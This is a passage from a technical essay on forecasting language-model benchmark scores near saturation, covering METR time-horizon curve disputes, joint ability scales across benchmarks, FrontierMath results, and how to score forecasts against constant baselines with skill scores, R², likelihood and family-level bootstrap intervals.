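| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10²³ | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A test with 100 questions could not distinguish between the curves on the first three models. It is useful to include a few models near the top in the fitting data because their scores show where the maximum is, although those scores are a poor guide to which of these models is more capable.

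Even a clear plateau may reflect the limits of current models rather than those of the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the 98th-percentile score among models with 13 billion parameters at a given date. Between the start and end of the data, this estimate rises from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecaster who treated an early estimate as a permanent limit for models of this size would have been far too low on both benchmarks, especially MATH.

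### The dispute over exponential and S-shaped progress

The same problem arose in 2026, when researchers disagreed about the overall course of AI progress. The dispute concerns data from METR, which tests how well AI agents complete long tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that it expects a model to complete half the time. METR had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019.

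Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's time-horizon results for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at that point, so the fit implies a plateau at twice the June 2025 horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the plateau would be at roughly four and a half hours or less.

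The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on these models, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few models with the longest horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Both errors were also measured on the models used for fitting, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues say that data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth, and they offer their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

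METR objects that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the maximum. This is a good reason to distrust the estimated plateau of four and a half hours, but it also means that METR's data cannot rule out a plateau further ahead.

Later models have already passed the plateau of the simple S-curve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, METR's estimate was at least 16 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have given less than six hours by then, so the original exponential was too low as well. (METR has enlarged its set of tasks since the first measurements, which makes the comparison approximate.)

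Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for the underlying language models by another for their training in step-by-step reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The model is consistent with the idea that a new technique can restart growth after the gains from an old one run out, but the data used to fit it can't show when the next technique will arrive.

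### A ceiling on a scale with no maximum

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it are limited in length. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR (2026), the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its crossing point lies at or beyond the edge of the data. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

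The shape of the curve matters more as a model nears this limit. METR found that success on very easy tasks strongly affects the fit, and that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A few failures on short tasks, perhaps from broken tasks, can distort a model's estimated time horizon because the fitted logistic curve has to approach 100% on short tasks. Suppose a model completes 75% of eight-hour tasks and 99.9% of one-minute tasks. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 26 hours and 80% at about 5.9 hours. If the model still completes 75% of eight-hour tasks but only 97% of one-minute tasks, the curve is much flatter and crosses 50% at about 139 hours and 80% at 3.8 hours. The model is slightly worse at trivial tasks, yet its 50% horizon is more than five times as long. Real fits use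 many more points, so a few failures shift them less.

In a forecasting test, a result in the unreliable region should count only as "at least 16 hours". Forecasts of 20 hours and 200 hours would then both count as correct. A forecast of "more than 16 hours" for every stronger model would probably pass too, so these results could not settle the disagreement between Ge and colleagues and METR. Settling it would require longer tasks, and METR usually measures a task's length by paying human experts to complete it.

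### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Harder tests help with forecasting only if the forecaster can relate their scores to those on the old ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model m a single ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Many solutions would fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope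 at 1.

Models that have taken several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, so that even models with no test in common can be compared. The two invented benchmarks with 200 questions can illustrate this if both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark, and a new model, which shares no test with the old one, scores 50% on the harder benchmark. The model that scored 98% and 20% has taken both. It is 3.9 units above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the harder one's, so the new model is 5.3 units above the old one.

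This link has a standard error of about 0.5, almost all of it from the score of 98%. A link is more precise if the shared models score away from both the floor and the ceiling. If the slopes are unknown too, one shared model is not enough. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to increase the overlap, but only about a fifth of the possible pairs of remaining models and benchmarks have scores.

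### From ability back to a score

The joined scale has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend its trend past the point where scores on individual benchmarks reach their maximum. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 in its high setting had an ability of 2.65. The ceiling applies again when the forecaster converts an ability back into a score. The next table does this for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3, using the two ends of the interval.

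| Time after GPT-5 | Forecast of ability | Forecast of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.10 to 3.32 | 57% to 72% |
| 3 years | 4.00 to 4.66 | 95% to 99% |

The uncertainty about ability triples between the two rows, while the range of scores shrinks from 15 points to 4. Someone who saw only the scores would think the forecast for the third year was the better one. A forecaster should therefore publish the forecast of ability next to the forecast of the score.

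### How well the joined scale has done in tests

Ho and colleagues tested the trend by extrapolating from the models available in September 2024. This extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after that date were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose the date because it was the hardest one for their method, so the small error is encouraging. However, this is a single test, and it compares the forecast with abilities that the same framework estimated. It does not show how accurate a forecast of a particular benchmark score would have been.

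A second check used METR's time horizons, which the framework does not take as input. The researchers fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models with both measurements, then tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation among the test models, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The joined scale therefore predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. However, the researchers split the models at random, so the check did not test extrapolation to stronger models.

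The framework's biggest simplification is using a single number for each model's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, it forecasts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models do worse than forecast and Gemini models do better. METR (2026) found an even larger gap between kinds of task, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. To forecast a score on a specialised benchmark, it may be better to extrapolate directly from earlier scores on that benchmark, as Ho and colleagues suggest.

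The main equation also sets the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark. If faulty questions limit a benchmark to 95%, its scores will lower the estimated ability of every model that has reached the limit. At the low end of the scale, Ho and colleagues probably overestimate how hard the newest benchmarks are, which would make forecasts for those benchmarks too low.

### How quickly a hard benchmark fills up

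Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, was one of the hardest benchmarks on their scale in December 2025. The best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name, and the commentary site noze cites 97.6% from OpenAI's tables. The best score had risen from near the floor to near the ceiling in 14 months.

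Forecasters had few useful scores during that time. Epoch AI tested models on the 48 problems it had not published, so each problem was worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro led the next model by one problem. The standard error was about 5 points for the score of 13% and 7 points for the score of 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the other 20, and Epoch AI did not find even this 30-point gap statistically significant.

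The early and late scores also come from different versions of the benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, Epoch AI released a revised set in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41. Epoch AI reports that the revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% may come from the corrections. Anyone using these results to test a forecasting method should first rerun the older models on the corrected problems.

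A forecast should also state in advance what happens if the benchmark changes. For example, the rules of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the end of 2026, switch to the updated problems if their difficulty is comparable. At one point, traders gave only about a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more.

Epoch AI has since moved to a much harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. Marking with Lean avoids the usual answer key, but the attainable maximum is unknown because nobody knows how many of the conjectures any method could settle. Epoch AI calls the selection highly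 subjective, because Bloom chose problems he considered important and difficult.

Astra is a poor link between the two tests because it scores at the ceiling of one and the floor of the other. Even if the tests had equal slopes, its scores would give an estimate of the difference in difficulty with a standard error of about 1.2 log-odds units. A benchmark of intermediate difficulty would connect them better. Researchers can avoid such gaps by introducing a harder benchmark while the leading models still have mid-range scores on the old one.

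### Judging correct answers

If no harder benchmark is ready, the answers to an old one may still show which models are better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests this idea on transcripts, the full records of how models solved each question. It defines saturation one question at a time, whereas the saturation index compares top scores. A question counts as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all get it right.

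The researchers used seven or eight models from each half-year as references and forecast the abilities of eight models from the next. A language model acting as judge saw two correct transcripts for the same saturated question and had to pick the one from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever transcript comes first. Comparisons between reference models showed how strongly the judge's preferences tracked known differences in ability. The researchers then used comparisons between new and reference models to place each new model on the ability scale. They measured each new model's actual ability on harder questions that the judge never saw.

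Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models had an error of 1.37. Three other methods, including one in which the judge graded transcripts one at a time, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. None of the three was significantly better than the baseline across the four subjects combined.

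The baseline is easy to beat, though, because newer models are usually stronger than older ones. In coding, the average ability of the study's models rose from about −0.9 in early 2025 to 0.3 in late 2025 and 1.3 in early 2026. A forecast for early 2026 that repeated the late 2025 average would have been 1.0 too low, while one that added the previous half-year's rise would have been only 0.2 too high. Adding the previous rise would be a fairer baseline for the average, although it can't rank models within a group as the judge can.

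The judge's advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. When the researchers repeated the test on ten earlier periods in those two subjects, pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of them.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the models to be forecast. In mathematics, the method underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a question with a slope of 1, that means forecasting a 50% chance of success when the real chance is 89% to 95%. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the mean squared error for the five to 3.37, but the reduction was not statistically significant. All the reference models predated the reasoning models, so comparing them could not show the judge how reasoning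 would alter the link between a transcript and a model's ability.

In later periods, accurate forecasts often depended on the reasoning text. Removing it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This could be a problem for closed models, whose developers usually hide that text. Even without it, though, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

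The method still needs some harder questions for calibration, because the researchers had to know the reference models' abilities before they could interpret the judge's choices. A forecaster could use a small, difficult test that only a few recent models have taken, then estimate the other models' abilities using transcripts from the old benchmark.

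## Scoring a forecast so that an easy test shows

Almost any forecast has a small error when scores are near the ceiling, so a reader can't judge whether a method works from its error alone. A mean squared error of 0.001 may be excellent on one test and worse than a constant forecast's error on another. A researcher should first score a few constant forecasts on the held-out models, then score the method on the same models and report the difference in error with its uncertainty.

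Published tests often omit the first step. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares six methods on past data from 38 models. Their average root mean squared errors on leading models range from 0.082 to 0.197. The comparison doesn't include a constant forecast, which would repeat the last leading score. Some of its test windows last only two months, and leading scores may hardly move in that time. Readers can't tell whether a constant forecast would have come close to an error of 0.082 or done much worse.

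### Two constants on the invented task

The table gives the mean squared error of two constant forecasts at the four cutoffs used earlier, first for all held-out models and then only for those that score between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Repeat the last fitting score | Always predict 100% | Held-out models in the transition range | Repeat the last score, transition range only | Always 100%, transition range only |
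|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0 | – | – |
| 10²² | 0.22 | 0.0036 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.60 | 0.053 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10²¹ | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

At 10²³, both constant forecasts look excellent. At 10²², the strongest model used in the fit scores only 0.50, halfway up the curve, and repeating the last score fails badly. But a guess of 100% still looks excellent, with a typical error of six percentage points, because three of the four held-out models score at the ceiling. The fourth scores 0.88 and accounts for 98% of the guess's total squared error.

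Lowering the cutoff, as Ruan and colleagues did for their arithmetic tasks, is therefore not enough. It reveals the weakness of repeating the last score long before that of always guessing 100%. Reporting the errors in the transition range separately reveals both. At a cutoff of 10²¹, always guessing 100% has an error of 0.17 over all held-out models but 0.35 in the transition range, slightly worse than repeating the last score.

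Errors outside the transition range still belong in the report. If a method forecasts 60% for a model that scores 99%, a table that covers only models with middling scores omits that error. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the average error separately for held-out models near the floor, in the transition range and near the ceiling, with the number of models in each group.

### Which constant to use

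Besides the last fitting score and 100%, the baseline can be the chance level or the average of the fitting scores. The chance level is the natural guess for a task on which strong models may still fail, and the average is a common default. On the invented task, the average is a very weak baseline. At 10²² it is 0.16, and its mean squared error is 0.65, three times that of the last score.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured a similar difference on real data. For 19 open models and 12 datasets of dated examples, they predicted each model's accuracy on the next period's examples from its accuracy on earlier ones. Repeating the latest score gave a mean absolute error about a third lower than averaging all earlier scores when the periods were years, and about a fifth lower when they were months. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error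 was 45% lower. A method can therefore beat the average and still have a larger error than repeating the latest score. These percentages do not carry over to forecasts for stronger models, because the study kept the models the same while the questions changed.

A simple reference does not have to be a constant. Weather forecasters have long used both the long-run average for the season and the latest observation. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that a weighted mixture of the two is more accurate than either, and that this finding had surprisingly little effect on how people judged forecasts. For benchmarks, a straight line through the last two fitting scores, capped at 100%, is easy to add. At 10²² on the invented task, with exact scores, its mean squared error is 0.00008, far below that of either constant.

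The researcher should write down the list of simple forecasts before seeing the held-out scores, then compare the method with the best of them. Adding constant forecasts afterwards is unfair to the method because some constant will always fit the results well.

### Why R² fails in the opposite direction

Many studies report R², the share of the variation in scores that the forecasts explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances of the held-out scores from their own mean)

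When the held-out scores barely vary, the denominator of R² is nearly zero, so even tiny errors can make R² very negative. With the cutoff at 10²³ on the invented task, the two held-out scores are 0.9975 and 0.9997, each about 0.001 from their mean. A forecast that repeats the last fitting score, 0.982, misses them by less than two percentage points, but its R² is about −240. The guess of 100% is wrong by at most a quarter of a point, and its R² is −1.7. Both forecasts would look excellent to someone who saw only the mean squared error and useless to someone who saw only R².

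R² compares the method with a constant forecast equal to the mean of the held-out scores. Nobody could know that mean in advance. No other constant can match it, so a constant forecast never has an R² above zero. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) uses a similarly demanding reference. It asks language models to predict benchmark results from written descriptions, and tests whether their errors are smaller than those of a constant set to the test-set average. GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 percentage points over 1,523 results from 2025. The significance test counts how often a forecast is closer than the constant but doesn't measure by how much.

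For the same size of error, R² is higher when the scores are more widely spread. In Ye and colleagues' easiest test, the best methods had a root mean squared error just under 0.05 and an R² just over 95%, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.22. If the standard deviation had been only 0.05, the same error would have given an R² of about zero.

This makes it risky to compare R² between groups of models. Ye and colleagues found lower R² for larger models and note that the denominator differs from group to group. A lower value may therefore mean larger errors, a narrower spread of scores, or both. Ruan and colleagues chose mean squared error as their main measure because their scores always lie between 0 and 1, which already puts the errors on a common scale, and because estimating the variance from a small test set would add noise to R².

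### Skill scores

A skill score compares the method with a reference that the forecaster could actually have used:

skill score = 1 − (error of the method) / (error of the reference forecast)

*Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of weather researchers, distinguishes accuracy, which is how close forecasts are to the outcome, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference such as chance or the latest observation. A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for one that is worse. A forecast of a benchmark score near the ceiling can easily be accurate without being skilful.

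The choice of reference can determine whether a method appears skillful, so readers need to know the reference to interpret a skill score. Suppose a method has a mean squared error of 0.1 on the invented task at 10²². Its skill score is 0.85 against the average of the fitting scores, 0.54 against the last score, and about −27 against the guess of 100%.

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the skill score as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, but benchmark scores contain sampling noise, so nobody can achieve all of it. With 100 questions per model and the cutoff at 10²³, noise alone adds about 0.000014 to every forecast's mean squared error, more than four times the error of the 100% guess against the true scores. Even a forecaster who knew both true scores would therefore have a skill score of only about 0.18 against that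 guess. At 10²², the same forecaster would get 0.92 and a fitted logistic curve about 0.8.

Skill scores also become unstable when the reference is nearly perfect, just as R² does when scores barely vary. Suppose a study has two tasks. On the first, the reference has an error of 0.1 and the method has an error of 0.02, so the skill score is 0.8. On the second, every model is at the ceiling. The reference has an error of 0.000003 and the method has an error of 0.00003, so the skill score is −9. The average skill score is −4.1, although the method does far better on the only task where the errors are large enough to matter. Averaging the errors over both tasks before computing the skill score gives 0.8.

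*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting data that change over time, reports skill scores relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. It also reports a win rate, the share of tasks on which one method has a lower error than another. A trivial task cannot dominate the win rate, but it counts as much as any other task, even if one method won only because of sampling noise.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes a further drawback: the percentage improvement over a base-rate forecast is not a "proper" score, so forecasters who know they will be judged by it do not always get the best expected result by stating their real beliefs. Publishing the errors of both the method and the reference next to the skill score lets readers check for themselves.

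### How much better than a constant is an S-curve?

Few studies in this field publish the error of a constant forecast alongside that of their own forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does, so readers can calculate a skill score. Its curve marks the 98th percentile of scores instead of predicting each model's score, so its error must be measured by something other than mean squared error.

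The researchers used the pinball loss, which is 0.98 times a model's distance from the forecast 98th-percentile curve if the model scores above it and 0.02 times the distance if it scores below. A model ten percentage points above the curve adds a loss of 0.098, and one ten points below adds 0.002. The average loss is lowest when about 98% of models lie below the curve. The table gives the averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

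| Forecast | Loss on the fitting period | Loss on the next period | Skill score on the next period, against the constant | Calibration error on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 0 | 3.60 points |
| One constant for each band of compute | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 0.20 | 2.81 points |
| S-curve | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 0.21 | 2.21 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 0.21 | 2.41 points |

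No forecast could bring this loss to zero, because models with the same compute differ widely in their scores, and most of them lie some way below even a perfect curve. The 21% improvement therefore understates how much of the possible improvement the S-curve achieved. The S-curve's loss on the period used to fit it, about 0.0041, gives a rough idea of the lowest attainable loss. By that standard, the S-curve achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over the constant. This figure is rough because the two periods contain different models.

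The table is good evidence that compute helps to forecast the best scores, but weak evidence that the relationship is S-shaped. Predicting a separate constant for each band of compute achieves nearly all of the gain, and the S-curve's loss is only 1.4% lower than that. If the study had compared the S-curve only with a single constant, readers might have credited the curve's shape with an improvement that comes almost entirely from knowing a model's compute.

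The calibration error measures how far the share of models at or below the curve is from 98%, averaged over bands of compute. It is 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for the constant. A forecaster who always predicted 100% would have an error of exactly 2.0 points, lower than any in the table, because no model can score above 100%. The pinball loss penalizes this uninformative forecast. For a model that scores 40%, the loss would be 0.012, about twice the single constant's average loss.

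It is less clear which of the six benchmarks produce the gain. The researchers plot the S-curve's loss for each benchmark but give the constant's loss only as an average over all six, so nobody can calculate a skill score for each one. Their other results offer some clues:

- On MMLU-Pro, larger models keep a clear advantage, and additional training after the main run does not remove it.
- On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the scores of leading closed models rise with compute. The same analysis found no such pattern on the hardest level of MATH.
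- On IFEval, the curve shifted upwards over time as it did on MATH, though by less. Additional training also raises scores most on these two benchmarks, so compute leaves more of the differences between models unexplained.
- On MUSR, larger models have no clear advantage before the additional training but a much clearer one after it.

The forecasts for BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR stayed well calibrated from one period to the next. A flat line can also be well calibrated if scores do not change, so this result does not show that compute helps on all four benchmarks.

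In an appendix on an older leaderboard, the researchers judged that all six benchmarks were saturated by the third of four periods. By then, more compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. A constant forecast would probably have done about as well as an S-curve on the other five.

### Raw scores, log-odds and likelihood

The size of an error near the ceiling depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points. *Prescriptive Scaling* also estimates how much model size raises the log-odds of the best attainable scores. At the end of the data, one extra unit in the logarithm of the parameter count adds 0.76 on MATH and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. For models with 13 billion parameters, this raises the best attainable score by three percentage points on MATH and eleven on MMLU-Pro, because they can already reach 94% on MATH but only 52% on MMLU-Pro.

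A forecaster can also use the binomial likelihood, the probability of getting the observed number of right answers if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and a model with k right answers out of n, a score of s = k/n, the log-likelihood lost compared with a perfect forecast is

k × ln(s/p) + (n − k) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

where a term with no answers in it counts as zero. The next table compares the three measures for a single model on 100 questions.

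| Right answers | Forecast | Squared error of the raw score | Squared error of the log-odds | Log-likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 89% | 0.01 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 99 | 99.9% | 0.00008 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0001 | infinite | 1.0 |
| 99 | 100% | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |

In raw score points, a ten-point error counts the same anywhere on the scale. This suits a reader who cares how many more questions a model will get right, but it hides how different 1 failure in 100 is from 11 in 100.

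Squared error in log-odds has the opposite fault. For a model that scores 99%, it penalizes a forecast of 99.9% almost as heavily as a forecast of 89%, although one unlucky answer could explain only the first miss. Errors on a few models near the ceiling or floor can then determine the result of the comparison.

Researchers often add half a right answer and half a wrong one to every result, to avoid infinite log-odds at scores of exactly 0 or 1. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.3 on 100 questions and 7.6 on 1,000, so the number of questions largely determines the size of the error.

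The likelihood accounts for the number of questions and handles a perfect score without correction. It has trouble only with a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which gives a contrary answer zero probability. If the reference is a constant forecast of 100%, a single mistake by one held-out model makes the reference's loss infinite, and any method with a finite loss then gets a perfect skill score of 1. The researcher can avoid this by fixing a slightly lower reference in advance, such as 99.5%.

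Likelihood penalizes small misses too heavily on very large benchmarks, because the formula treats sampling noise as the only source of error. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, forecasting 62% for a model that scores 60% loses nearly 12 units of log-likelihood, more than the ten-point miss in the table's second row. No forecasting method is accurate enough to make sampling noise the main source of error on such a benchmark, so the largest benchmarks would dominate any total across benchmarks. An error distribution that allows for extra variation between models, such as the beta-binomial, reduces this problem.

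Researchers disagree on whether a skill score makes sense for logarithmic measures. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) rules it out for the log score. But *Kairosis* (2024), which describes a way to combine probability forecasts, calculates it for yes-or-no questions, where a perfect forecast has a log score of zero. The log-likelihood lost also has a best value of zero, so dividing one loss by another is reasonable here.

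For most tests, squared error on the raw score in the transition range is the easiest result to interpret, and likelihood is the better measure near the floor and ceiling. Log-odds are more useful for fitting a curve than for judging its forecasts at the ends of the scale.

### Few held-out models from few families

A method's advantage over a constant may be luck, especially when the test has few held-out models. If the two were equally good, the method would still come closer on both of two held-out models a quarter of the time. Even if the method came closer on every model, the test would need at least five independent models for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

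Forecast errors for models from the same family are correlated, because a method that underestimates one model will often underestimate the others. If each family has m held-out models and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the errors were independent. With 30 models in six families of five and a correlation of 0.6, this factor is 3.4, so the 30 models provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

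Leaderboards can exaggerate the amount of data even more. For its first period, *Prescriptive Scaling* lists ten base models with at least ten fine-tuned versions each. Of these 436 versions, 299 come from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All versions of a base model have the same estimated training compute, so the 436 versions cover at most ten levels of compute.

The researcher can allow for this by averaging the difference in squared error (constant minus method) within each family, then treating each family as one observation. Suppose the differences for six families are 0.020, 0.012, 0.008, 0.003, −0.002 and −0.005. The method is better by 0.006 on average, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.016, so the constant may be just as good. If each family has five models with the same difference and the researcher counts them as 30 independent results, the interval narrows to between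 0.003 and 0.009, and the method appears to be better.

A bootstrap does the same job without assuming a particular distribution. A program draws whole families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) resamples questions instead of model families, keeping each question's five forecasts together. One of its training methods improved the average squared error of the probability forecasts by 0.013. The 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.026, excluded zero, but the 99% interval did not.

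Skill scores need an interval too, and it has to include the uncertainty in the reference's error as well as the method's, as *GraphCast* (2022) explains for weather forecasts. This can be done by recalculating both errors on every resample. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026), a study of financial forecasts, did this by resampling its five test periods. One method had an average skill score of 6.4%, but its 95% interval included zero.

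Even a careful bootstrap gives only rough intervals when there are very few families. Six families allow just 462 different draws, and the intervals are usually too narrow. With one or two families, the researcher should list the error for each held-out model instead of giving an interval.
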